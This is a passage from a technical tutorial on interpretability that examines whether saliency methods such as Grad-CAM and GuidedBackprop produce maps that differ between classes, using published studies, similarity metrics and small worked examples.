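| Grad-CAM, related classes | (4, 3, 2, 0) | (3.2, 2.8, 2.4, 0) | +1 |

GuidedBackprop scores +1 although the two logits depend on the pixels in very different ways. Grad-CAM scores −0.39 or +1 depending only on which classes we compare. Before its final ReLU, the maps for the opposed classes are (4, 1, −2, 0) and (−2, 1, 4, 0), with a correlation of −0.8. The ReLU sets the negative cells to zero, which hides part of the opposition and changes the correlation to −0.39.

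Rank correlation does not depend on the overall size of the values. If the map for "dog" were the map for "cat" divided by a thousand, the score would still be +1, even though the map showed almost no support for "dog".

### What people could tell from the maps

Selvaraju and colleagues ran the test with human raters instead of a correlation. They chose photos from the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset that had exactly two labelled categories. For each category, they made maps from two networks, VGG-16 and the older AlexNet, using GuidedBackprop, DeconvNet and the product of each with Grad-CAM. They showed the maps to 43 paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked which of the two categories each map depicted. The study covered 90 photo-category pairs, or 360 maps, with nine ratings for each.

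The workers named the right category in 61.23 percent of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and in 44.44 percent with GuidedBackprop alone. DeconvNet scored 53.33 percent alone and 61.23 percent when multiplied by Grad-CAM. Guessing between two categories gives about 50 percent, so the GuidedBackprop maps did not help. Guided Grad-CAM did, but workers were still wrong in almost four cases out of ten. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that DeconvNet discriminates between classes better than GuidedBackprop, although its maps look worse. With only 90 pairs per method, that comparison is less secure than the one between GuidedBackprop and Guided Grad-CAM.

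In the study by Selvaraju and colleagues, an answer counted as right if it named the category for which the researchers had made the map. A map could therefore succeed only by marking something that people associate with that category, and networks don't always rely on such things. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, used Grad-CAM to look for photos that a network had labelled correctly for a bad reason. In some of them, the map for "person" marked a horse or a motorbike. The same network also reported a person in a photo that contained only a motorbike, which suggests that the maps were right. A worker in the earlier study who saw a "person" map that marked a horse would probably have answered "horse", and the faithful map would have counted as a failure.

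Selvaraju and colleagues also ran a test in which the overall strength of a map matters. They computed maps for the five classes that a network rated most likely in a photo. A map counted as a hit if its brightest point lay on an object of its class, or if the photo contained no such object and the map's maximum stayed below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58 percent, against 60.30 percent for contrastive excitation backprop, a method that subtracts evidence for other classes. The strength of a Grad-CAM map therefore carries some information about whether the class is present. Rescaling every map to run from 0 to 1 removes this information.

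In another example, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photo of a dog and a cat, too slightly for a person to notice, until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog, and the map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat. They count this as robustness, but it also means that a well-placed map for a class is not evidence that the network gives that class a high probability.

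### The likeliest class against the least likely

Rebuffi and colleagues turned the comparison into an automatic test. They ran VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet photos, one from each class, and made maps for each photo's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes. For one photo, these were "Cardigan Welsh corgi" and "black widow spider". The photo has no spider in it, so they expected the spider map to be uninformative and wanted the rank correlation between the two maps to be close to 0.

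GuidedBackprop scored close to 1 at every layer Rebuffi and colleagues tried. Contrastive excitation backprop came closest to 0. Three other methods had negative scores: Grad-CAM, Grad with the channels summed and their signs kept, and linear approximation, which is Grad\*Input computed at an inner layer. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that summing the channels at each position works like a vote. The network has learned opposite relationships for the corgi and the spider, so channels that count for one tend to count against the other.

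The choice of classes makes such a reversal likely. As the previous section showed, the Grad\*Input map of a network without biases adds up to the logit. The most likely class has the highest logit of all 1,000, and the least likely class has the lowest, which is usually negative. If both totals come mainly from the dog, because most of the active units respond to it, the dog is strongly positive in the map for the most likely class and strongly negative in the map for the least likely. We would therefore expect a negative score from a method that preserves signs. GuidedBackprop drops negative signals, so it loses most of what would make the two maps differ.

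Li and colleagues ran the same comparison as part of a larger study of seven saliency methods. They used two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and two photo collections whose images often show several objects, PASCAL VOC 2012 and COCO 2017. They measured similarity with Pearson correlation, which compares the values rather than their ranks. The table gives averages over the four combinations of network and collection.

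| Method | Correlation between the two maps |
|---|---|
| GuidedBackprop | 0.99 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.516 |
| Grad | 0.461 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 0.226 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 |
| Occlusion | −0.099 |
| RISE | −0.239 |

Occlusion and RISE cover parts of a photo and record how the class score changes, without using gradients. Occlusion uses a sliding square, and RISE uses random masks. In a photo where "cat" was the most likely class and "bed" the least likely, each method's maps for the two classes marked complementary regions, while the two GuidedBackprop maps were almost identical.

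GuidedBackprop's result is the same in both studies, but Grad's differs. Rebuffi and colleagues found a negative correlation for Grad, while Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.461. The studies used different photos and training, and Rebuffi and colleagues also took gradients inside the network, not only at the pixels. Grad's score therefore can't be a fixed property of the method. It depends on how much the two logits have in common in a particular network.

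Blank maps may account for part of Grad-CAM's average of 0.013, which looks ideal if the target is 0. In the example with two channels, (4, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 4, 0), a class with weights of −0.5 for both has the weighted sum (−2, −2, −2, 0), and the ReLU turns every cell to 0. The least likely class is most prone to blank maps because most of the active channels count against it. The correlation between a blank map and any other map is undefined, so a program has to drop the photo or enter a number such as 0. A blank map is reasonable when nothing supports the class, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM can separate the evidence for two classes when there is some for each.

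### The true class against a random one

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, compared the map for the true class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using SSIM on 200 validation photos. Modified backpropagation methods, which replace the gradient rule on the backward pass, scored very close to 1, meaning their maps barely changed with the class. These methods included GuidedBackprop, DeconvNet and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. The remaining methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, which gives the same map as Grad\*Input in a ReLU network, does not have the fault of ignoring the class.

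Scores of 0.4 to 0.8 are still high for a comparison between, say, a spaniel and a randomly chosen object, given that Grad maps score almost 0 against random noise. The scores are high partly because Grad maps discard signs. Sixt and colleagues describe a Grad map as the sum of absolute values over the colour channels, so opposite effects on the two logits count as agreement.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that the choice of images kept users from noticing sooner how little GuidedBackprop and similar methods respond to the class. MNIST, the small-photo collection CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mostly show one kind of object per image, and a map that outlines the only object looks right whichever class it is supposed to explain. People can also blame the network for an odd map, since they have no correct map to compare it with. Sixt and colleagues add that the fault may do little harm in some applications,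 such as brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where local details are enough to predict the disease and the scan contains no competing object.

### The two likeliest classes

A user who asks why a network chose one dog breed over another needs maps that separate two plausible answers, which is harder than separating a corgi from a spider. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested this in *CASE*. They sampled 1,000 ImageNet validation photos for each of four networks and kept those the network classified correctly. For each photo, they made one map for the most likely class and one for the second most likely, took the brightest 5 percent of pixels in each, and calculated the share of these pixels that the two maps had in common.

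A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50 percent, with a p-value under 0.05. Williamson and colleagues used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the photos by how far their overlap is from 50 percent, then compares the ranks of the photos below 50 percent with those above it. A p-value near 1 means that the overlaps tend to be above 50 percent. The 50 percent threshold is lenient, since the brightest 5 percent of two unrelated maps would share only about 5 percent of their pixels.

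| Network | Layer used for Grad-CAM | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | standard choice | 1 | fail |
| VGG-19 | standard choice | 1 | fail |
| ConvNeXt-Large | standard choice | 0.87 | fail |
| DenseNet-201 | last convolution | below 0.0001 | pass |
| DenseNet-201 | final normalization layer | 1 | fail |

ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network. In DenseNet, each layer within a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block. Four other methods in the Grad-CAM family had mixed results on the four networks. Only the researchers' own method, which removes evidence shared with easily confused classes, passed the test on all four networks and at both DenseNet layers.

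### Why Grad-CAM passes one test and fails another

Grad-CAM separates the most likely class from the least likely, but on three of the four networks it fails to separate the most likely class from the second most likely. Both results can hold because only the channel weights differ between classes. The weights for a corgi and a spider are very different, but two breeds of dog can share most of their weights, as the related classes did in the worked example.

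The similarity measure also affects the result. Rank correlation uses the whole map, so a region that is moderately bright for one class and dark for the other lowers the score, whereas the top-5-percent overlap depends only on the brightest region. In ResNet-50, a Grad-CAM map is a 7 by 7 grid before enlargement, so each cell covers about 2 percent of the photo and the brightest 5 percent is about two and a half cells. When a photo shows one dog and the two most likely classes are both dog breeds, the same two or three cells may be brightest in both maps even if the maps differ in many other places.

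Negative evidence can't affect the overlap either. Suppose pointed ears count for one breed and against another, while the muzzle counts equally for both. If the muzzle is the brightest part of both maps, the overlap is complete. The ears would be positive in one map and negative in the other, but Grad-CAM's ReLU sets the negative value to 0, and the overlap counts only the top 5 percent of each map.

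The DenseNet results show how much the choice of layer matters. Williamson and colleagues counted the active channels in each layer and found fewer than 20 for a typical class at DenseNet's last convolution, compared with several hundred in the layers they used for the other networks. They conclude that this layer contains a small set of features specific to each class. At the final normalization layer, where nearly all channels are active, the maps for the two classes overlap again. When they retrained DenseNet five times on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 categories, every method passed at the last convolution each time, so the effect was not specific to one training run.

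Grad-CAM may pass the test at DenseNet-201's last convolution because its maps there omit the evidence that the two classes share, even though the network uses that evidence for both. This layer produces only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, and the rest come from earlier layers, so the maps leave out most of what the classifier receives. With only 32 channels in the layer, it is also less remarkable that fewer than 20 are active. The final normalization layer contains all 1,920 channels, so a map made there is more complete, and it fails the test.

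Much earlier layers are no better, because averaging the gradient there removes most of its class information. Anyone who reports that Grad-CAM is or isn't class-discriminative therefore needs to name the classes, the layer and the similarity measure.

### What score a faithful map should get

Rebuffi and colleagues aim for a score of 0, while Li and colleagues accept anything close to 0 or below it. For some networks, the right score is clearly negative. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) describes a network that sorts mathematical curves into two classes from a list of numbers, one for each prime. After a few rounds of training, the average gradient for one class was roughly the negative of the average gradient for the other. The tutorial calls this the correct signature for a network that chooses between two classes by the sign of a statistic. A change that raises one logit lowers the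 other, so a faithful pair of maps should have a signed correlation near −1. If the signs were dropped, the same pair would score about +1 and appear to fail completely.

A faithful pair can also score +1 with the signs kept. In the small network, hidden unit 1 has a weight of 1 for both classes. If we raise both weights to 5, the logits for the image change from 21 and 27 to 141 and 147. Their difference is still 6, so the softmax gives the same probabilities as before, and this holds for every other image too. But the Grad maps become (3, 13, 26, 38) for A and (6, 16, 23, 29) for B, which rank the pixels in the same order. Grad's score rises from −0.4 to +1, although each map is still the exact gradient of its logit. The maps agree because most of each logit now comes from hidden unit 1, which has the same weight for both classes.

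The right score thus depends on how much evidence the two classes share in a given network, which can't be determined from the class probabilities. Williamson and colleagues partly accept this, writing that maps for an airplane and a barbell should differ more than maps for a terrier and a poodle, but their test applies the same 50 percent threshold to every pair. When the maps for two terriers fail, they may be accurately showing that the network used the same head for both classes. That explanation would be hard to defend for an airplane and a barbell.

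One way round the difficulty is to choose photos in which the evidence for different classes ought to lie in different places. Selvaraju and colleagues did this informally with a network that answers questions about photos. When the network was asked about the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap, Grad-CAM marked the lower red part for the answer "red", the cap for "yellow", and the whole hydrant for "yellow and red". *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses a photo in which a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, gives "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. Its method searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the probability of a class. Two searches that differed only in the class found visibly different regions. Because the network gives both classes a substantial probability, the difference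 can't come from a blank map for an absent class. These are single examples, though, so they don't give a success rate.

### Why random maps pass

If a method ignored the photo and the network and filled every map with new random numbers, the two maps for a photo would have a correlation near 0, which is the score Rebuffi and colleagues wanted. The maps would share about 5 percent of their brightest pixels, so the method would easily pass Williamson and colleagues' test. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit by calling a low class correlation necessary but not sufficient. However, a low correlation isn't necessary when classes share most of their evidence, as the small network shows.

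The same weakness applies to text models. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) tests explanations that score each word or word piece in a transformer text classifier's input. It compares the explanation for one class with the explanation for the next class in the list, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs of pieces appear in the same order in both. Raw attention weights and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, had to score near 1, because a network computes its attention weights on the forward pass, before anyone chooses a class to explain. Several methods that use gradients scored below 0.05, which *Contrast-CAT* treats as a sign that they work soundly, but random scores for the words would also have passed.

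Noise in real maps can also lower the similarity between maps for different classes, just as it can lower similarity in a weight-randomization test. A useful baseline is how much the map changes when the class stays the same and a little noise is added to the photo.

Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, measured both quantities for Grad-CAM with SSIM to find out whether the way a network is trained affects the quality of its maps. Ordinary training adjusts the class probabilities directly, whereas contrastive training teaches the network to form similar internal representations of images from the same class and different ones for images from different classes. They expected contrastive training to make the maps more specific to the class. They compared the map for the predicted class with the map for another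 class chosen at random, and trained each network five times. The table gives their averages for ResNet-50 on a 50-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | Same class, slightly noisy photo | Different class, same photo |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (cross-entropy) | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Supervised contrastive | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Triplet, another contrastive method | 0.39 | 0.28 |

Arrighi and colleagues report that contrastive training made the maps less specific to the class. The last column alone supports this, but the middle column makes the comparison less clear. With ordinary training, a little noise lowered the similarity to 0.38, and changing the class lowered it by a further 0.18. With supervised contrastive training, the maps were more stable under noise, and changing the class lowered the similarity by a further 0.27. SSIM differences are not an exact scale, but the lower score for ordinary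 training in the last column may be due as much to unstable maps as to class discriminativeness. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training scored 0.54 with noise and 0.003 with a different class, so the choice of class clearly had a large effect of its own there.

A better test would specify how the maps should differ as well as require that they do. *ConEx* (2026) uses such a test from FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial bird pictures whose classes differ in parts such as the beak, wings and tail. For each picture, the test selects two classes that each share two parts with the bird shown, with no part in common between the two pairs. The beak and wings might fit class 1, for instance, and the tail and feet class 2. The method makes a map for each class, and the test adds up the importance that each map gives to each pair of parts:

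TS = (1/2N) Σ ( [P₁(map 1) > P₁(map 2)] + [P₂(map 2) > P₂(map 1)] )

P₁ is the total importance of the parts that fit class 1, P₂ is the total for class 2, and N is the number of pictures. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A method scores 1 if both pairs of parts always gain importance when the method explains the class they fit. Identical maps score 0 because neither total is ever larger. Random maps score about 0.5, so a random method can't pass just by producing two different maps. The test assumes that the network recognizes birds by these parts, which is safer for artificial birds than for photos, where the background or a nearby object can reveal the class.

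## Why GuidedBackprop hardly depends on the class

To make one map for "cat" and another for "dog", GuidedBackprop runs the same backward pass twice and changes only the signal it starts from. Both passes use the same record of which ReLUs were active and which unit had the largest value in each max-pooling block, because this record comes from the forward pass, which doesn't depend on the class. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested how much the starting signal matters. They ran AlexNet on a photo of a house, kept the record from that forward pass, and started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another unit picked at random, and from a random positive mixture of all units. The maps barely differed, especially when the pass started from a deep layer.

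Mahendran and Vedaldi found this for DeconvNet, Grad and a close relative of GuidedBackprop that they had built. The result for Grad is hard to reconcile with later measurements, in which its maps differed clearly between classes. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the maps by eye, so they may have missed changes in sign and fine detail. They also tried eight versions of the backward pass, and only those that applied a ReLU to the backward signal reproduced the photo's edges. GuidedBackprop differs from Grad only in applying this ReLU.

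### How active filters add up to the photo

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain the effect with a network that has learned nothing. It has an input layer, a convolutional layer with a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the logits. All weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0. The logit of class k is

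S_k(x) = Σ_j Σ_i V_ijk · ReLU(w_i · y_j)

Here y_j is the j-th patch of the photo, w_i is the i-th filter, and V_ijk is the weight that connects this filter at this patch to class k. For each patch, GuidedBackprop takes the filters with w_i · y_j > 0, multiplies each by ReLU(V_ijk), and adds the results at the patch's position in the map. The class affects the map only through the weights V.

Suppose a two-pixel patch is (3, 1) and there are eight filters: (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and their negatives. Only the first four are active, because their products with the patch are positive. They add up to (3, 1), which is the patch itself. An active filter always points roughly the same way as the patch, because otherwise their product would be negative. When the active filters are added, their components perpendicular to the patch tend to cancel.

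Two classes might weight the active filters in opposite ways:

| Active filter | Weight for class A | Weight for class B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 1 |

Grad uses all four weights and gives opposite results for the two classes, (1, 1) for A and (−1, −1) for B. GuidedBackprop drops the negative weights and gives (2, 1) for A and (1, 0) for B. Both are within 19 degrees of the patch, although the classes share no positively weighted filter.

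With hundreds of random filters, each class keeps a different half of the active ones, and both halves have nearly the same average. If c is the standard deviation of the weights, ReLU(V) averages c/√(2π) and the filters, counting inactive ones as zero, average c/√(2π) times the patch scaled to length 1. The average contribution per filter is therefore

(c²/2π) · y_j/|y_j|

The expression no longer contains the class k. If the patches have similar lengths, putting them back in place gives the photo, up to a constant factor. For Grad, the weights V average 0, so the photo cancels out and leaves noise. DeconvNet keeps only positive signals, but it includes the inactive filters, and the average over all filters is also 0.

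### What local connections and max pooling add

The average is accurate only if there are enough filters for the size of the patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that a 3 by 3 colour patch needs at most about 1,000 filters for an error below 0.1. A fully connected unit, by contrast, receives the whole photo as one patch, or 150,528 numbers for a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels.

Their experiments with a photo of a tabby cat support this. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, GuidedBackprop produced a recognizable cat, while Grad and DeconvNet produced noise. When they replaced the convolutional layer with 4,096 fully connected units, all three methods produced noise. Even when they reduced the photo to 64 by 64 pixels and used 70,000 fully connected units, GuidedBackprop's map was worse than with 64 convolutional filters.

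Max pooling makes DeconvNet behave like GuidedBackprop. The largest value in a block usually belongs to an active unit, so sending the signal back to that unit has most of the effect of the missing ReLU mask. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to the random network, DeconvNet's map changed from noise to a recognizable cat. The match is imperfect because a block may have no active unit or several, and they suggest that this causes the odd textures in DeconvNet maps.

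For deeper random networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the signal reaching the first hidden layer is still approximately random with mean 0, so the same calculation applies. In a random VGG-16, both GuidedBackprop and DeconvNet reproduced the photo's fine detail.

### What remains true after training

The weight vectors of trained filters are spread unevenly across directions. First-layer filters mostly respond to edges, so a patch of plain sky activates few of them and fades from the map. Higher layers filter out more patches. Nie and colleagues therefore describe GuidedBackprop on a trained network as partial image recovery.

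That alone doesn't explain why the class still has so little effect. Nie and colleagues argue that the GuidedBackprop map is almost the same for every unit in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. The map for a class would then be a sum of positive multiples of nearly identical maps, so changing the class would change only the map's strength. They support this by showing that two of these units have very similar weight histograms, but this is weak evidence because two units can have the same collection of weights attached to different inputs.

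Their experiments are more convincing. They loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. Each additional trained convolutional layer removed more of the background from the GuidedBackprop map. Once they had loaded the weights up to the start of the last convolutional block, loading more hardly changed the map, even when they included the fully connected layers. They also measured the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet photos. The average distance was much larger for Grad than for GuidedBackprop or DeconvNet.

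In another test, they altered a photo of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The Grad map changed a lot, but the GuidedBackprop map barely changed. This test is weaker evidence than the other two, because Grad maps can change sharply under small alterations even when the predicted class stays the same.

The results of Nie and colleagues suggest that GuidedBackprop maps have some connection to the network's decisions, although the paper concludes that they are in principle unrelated. A simple edge detector marked edges everywhere in their photos, while GuidedBackprop left out some of the background because of trained convolutional layers, whose features the network also uses to decide. The map doesn't show how the final layers weigh those features for and against each class.

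### How non-negative matrices remove the class

Other methods share this fault. In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) found that passing back only positive gradients also makes layer-wise relevance propagation and RectGrad, a variant of GuidedBackprop with a stricter filter, insensitive to the predicted output. Sixt and colleagues prove why this happens for methods that use the z⁺ rule, including some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. The z⁺ rule distributes the logit layer by layer but counts only positive contributions.

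For a given photo, each layer then multiplies the backward signal by a matrix with no negative entries, so the whole backward pass is a product of such matrices. As the chain gets longer, the product approaches a matrix of rank 1, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector. Three small matrices are enough to see the trend, with A nearest the pixels and C nearest the logits. Semicolons separate the rows:

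A = [2 1; 1 3], B = [1 2; 1 1], C = [3 1; 1 2]

| Product | First column | Second column | Angle between them | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 45° | 0.71 |
| AB | (3, 4) | (5, 5) | 8° | 0.990 |
| ABC | (14, 17) | (13, 14) | 3° | 0.998 |

If the starting signal is (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for the other, the two maps are the columns of ABC. With each column scaled so that its entries add up to 1, they are (0.45, 0.55) and (0.48, 0.52). The columns become more similar because each multiplication replaces them with positive mixtures of the old columns, which lie between the old ones. With negative entries, the new columns can lie outside that range. Changing B to [1 −2; 1 1] and C to [3 −1; 1 2] gives the columns (6, 13) and (−9, −2), which are 127 degrees apart.

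At rank 1, every starting signal leads to the same map, up to a factor, so the last layer, which determines the class, could only rescale the map or reverse its sign. The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Fully connected layers meet these conditions, but convolutions slow convergence. 1×1 filters never mix positions, so the columns converge separately at each position, and the last layer can still make one region brighter than another. Larger, overlapping filters mix neighbouring positions and make the convergence more global.

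Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. After seven multiplications, the product's columns pointed in the same direction to within rounding error.

They then measured convergence in real networks with cosine similarity convergence:

1. Run the network on a photo and choose a layer.
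2. Replace the backward signal at that layer with two different random vectors.
3. Send both back towards the pixels by the method's own rules.
4. At each layer on the way, compute the cosine of the angle between the two signals. In convolutional layers, do this separately at each position.

A cosine of 1 means that the starting signal no longer affects the direction of the result. Sixt and colleagues tested five random vectors on each of 200 photos, and the median cosine reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified backpropagation methods, including GuidedBackprop. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, which is equivalent to Grad\*Input. One version of relevance propagation that gives negative contributions a large weight converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy. DeepLIFT also converged when Sixt and colleagues removed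 the interaction between its positive and negative signals.

Although GuidedBackprop reached 0.99, the theorem doesn't cover it. Its backward pass multiplies by the network's ordinary weights, many of which are negative, and applies a ReLU to the signal, which makes the pass non-linear. For example, this ReLU turns separate signals of 2 and −2 into 2 and 0, which add up to 2, but if the signals are added first, the result is 0. A fixed matrix would give the same total either way, so the backward pass has no single product of matrices whose rank could fall. For GuidedBackprop, Sixt and colleagues refer to the image-recovery analysis by Nie and colleagues.

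### Filtering as alignment with the photo

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers one explanation for both groups of methods. It defines alignment as the cosine similarity between the map and the photo, and a negative filtering rule as a backward rule that drops terms to increase the product of the backward signal and the layer's input. GuidedBackprop, RectGrad and the z⁺ rule all fit this definition.

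The small network from earlier sections shows the increase. For the photo (4, 3, 2, 1), the dot product of the photo and class A's Grad map is the logit, 30 + 5 − 14 = 21. GuidedBackprop drops the −14, so the product rises to 35. For class B it rises from 27 to 37. A larger product doesn't necessarily mean better alignment, because the map's length also changes. The cosine between map and photo rises from 0.33 to 0.53 for A but falls from 0.90 to 0.70 for B. Three hidden units are too few for their components perpendicular to the photo to cancel.

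Zheng and colleagues prove that the map approaches the photo in a network with one hidden layer of many units and isotropic random weights, meaning that every direction is equally likely. Isotropy is a weaker assumption than normally distributed weights. A second theorem addresses deeper networks, where the backward signal and the activations are no longer independent. It assumes that the units' weight vectors are at right angles and have equal lengths. If the signal entering a layer from above already matches that layer's activations, the signal leaving the layer is at least as well aligned with the input as it would be if the entering signal were random, so alignment in upper layers can improve alignment in lower ones.

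One experiment on VGG-16 replaced the ordinary gradient rule with a filtering rule, one layer at a time from the top. The map aligned more closely with the photo as more layers used the filter. The increase was smaller with trained weights, which are further from being orthogonal and equal in length.

They also designed experiments to separate their account from its rivals:

| Older explanation | What Zheng and colleagues did | Result |
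|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues: random normal weights recover the photo | Drew weights from a ring, which is isotropic but not normal, and from a uniform range, which is neither | The ring matched normal weights; the uniform range did much worse |
| Sixt and colleagues: the product converges to rank 1 | Set most weights in the top layers to zero instead of randomizing them | The maps lost much of their content |
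| Large activations dominate and survive randomization | Started the backward pass from only the largest or only the smallest active units | The maps differed at low layers but not at high ones |

The ring result shows that recovery doesn't need normally distributed weights. This doesn't refute Nie and colleagues, who assumed such weights for their proof but never showed that others would fail. The experiment with zeros shows that these maps can respond to changes in the top layers if the changes are drastic enough. It isn't decisive against Sixt and colleagues, because their theorem excludes matrices with columns of zeros, and setting most weights to zero may produce such columns. The main advantage of the alignment account is that it covers both GuidedBackprop and the z⁺ rule.

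### Does the map show what the network used?

Zheng and colleagues reply to critics that GuidedBackprop maps show the input information the network uses for its decision, rather than scoring each pixel's importance. If so, a map that stays the same from class to class may be correct, since the network processes the same photo whichever logit the map is computed for.

To test the idea, they took GuidedBackprop maps from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, rescaled each map to the range of an ordinary photo, and fed it back into the network. They then compared the inputs to the final layer, weighted for the class in question, with those for the original photo. The scores fell into two groups, one for maps that roughly preserved the decision and one for maps that changed it considerably. The network made fewer mistakes on the photos whose maps preserved the decision. Deleting the low-valued pixels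 from the photo instead gave scores that were less closely related to accuracy.

This shows that the maps often contain enough for the network to reach the same answer, but not that they identify what the answer depended on. A picture of an object's edges might preserve the decision whichever method produced it, so the test needs a comparison with an ordinary edge detector. The reply also has a problem with random networks, where GuidedBackprop recovers nearly the whole photo although the network has learned nothing about any class. In that case, "information used" can only mean information that passed through active units.

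The maps can be useful in that narrower sense. Zheng and colleagues looked at a photo of a loupe, a small magnifying glass, that VGG-16 had labelled "tub". They started the backward pass from the activations of successively higher layers, without choosing a class. Colour and background faded, while a drain and a human figure became more prominent. Such maps could show a developer what survives to the upper layers. But the people reading the map made the connection between the drain and "tub", since the backward pass contained no information about that class.

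The reply therefore supports using GuidedBackprop to show which features get through the network, but not to explain a single logit. Sarpong and Commey similarly conclude that a map that hardly responds to a model's weights cannot by itself support strong claims about the model's reasoning. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025), a paper on diagnosing a heart condition, still describes GuidedBackprop as measuring each input feature's relevance to a chosen output score. Most of the evidence against that interpretation comes from photo classifiers, so a heart-signal network would need its own test, but the method's definition gives no reason to expect a different result.

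### Why Grad-CAM fails at early layers

Grad-CAM also fails to distinguish between classes when we compute it at an early layer, because it averages the gradient over positions and so uses the same channel weights everywhere. This matters little at the last convolutional layer, where different channels respond to different objects, but an early channel might respond equally to the edges of a cat on the left and a dog on the right.

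Suppose a channel has values (3, 3) at two positions, with gradients of (3, −1) for "cat" and (−1, 3) for "dog". Both gradients average 1, so the channel contributes (3, 3) to both maps. Multiplying the values by the gradients at each position, without first averaging the gradients, would give (9, −3) for "cat" and (−3, 9) for "dog". Rebuffi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's features to check how specific they are. Its accuracy generally rose with depth, which fits this explanation.

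They also compared layers with the pointing game, which scores a hit when the brightest point of a class's map is on an object of that class or within 15 pixels of it. They used the PASCAL VOC 2007 test photos and a harder subset in which the object fills less than a quarter of the photo and another class is present. The table gives the percentage of hits for each method at its best layer.

| Method | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, hard | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, hard |
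|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 | 82.3 | 86.6 | 74.0 |
| Grad\*Input at an inner layer | 90.2 | 81.9 | 86.4 | 74.5 |
| Grad | 83.9 | 70.3 | 86.6 | 66.4 |
| GuidedBackprop | 82.3 | 67.9 | 75.8 | 53.0 |

Always pointing at the centre of the photo scores 69.6 percent on all photos and 42.4 percent on the hard ones, where a second class is present and the target is small. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored lower at every earlier layer than at the last convolutional layer, and at most of those earlier layers it scored below this baseline. GuidedBackprop scores fairly well on the full set because marking the main object is often enough, but on VGG-16 its score is almost 23 points lower on the hard photos.

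Although the pointing game measures plausibility, the network and photos are the same at every layer, so the network's reliance on the background can't easily explain why Grad-CAM finds the object at one layer and misses it at the others. The results of combining maps from several layers of VGG-16 also support the averaging explanation. Combining them lowered Grad-CAM's score on all photos from 86.6 to 80.6 percent, while the score of Grad\*Input, which keeps a separate gradient for each position, rose slightly from 86.4 to 86.9 percent.

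## Methods that subtract what other classes share

Even an exact gradient can mislead a user about the network's answer, because a logit can contain a part that doesn't affect that answer. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 3 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The added amount can also vary from image to image, and *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that it then changes the gradient of every logit.

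### A term that every logit shares

Let g(x) be any function of the image, and add it to all the logits. The probability of class c becomes

e^(S_c + g) / Σ_k e^(S_k + g) = e^g · e^(S_c) / (e^g · Σ_k e^(S_k)) = e^(S_c) / Σ_k e^(S_k)

which is the same as before. The gradient of the logit becomes ∇S_c + ∇g. The Grad map therefore gains ∇g, and the Grad\*Input map gains x_i · ∂g/∂x_i at each pixel. With g = −S_A, the logit of A is 0 for every image and its Grad map is blank, yet the network classifies every photo exactly as it did before.

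Raising hidden unit 1's weight from 1 to 5 for both classes in the small network was a shift of this kind.

| Grad map | Original network | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | (−1, 1, 6, 10) | (3, 13, 26, 38) |
| Class B | (2, 4, 3, 1) | (6, 16, 23, 29) |
| B minus A | (3, 3, −3, −9) | (3, 3, −3, −9) |

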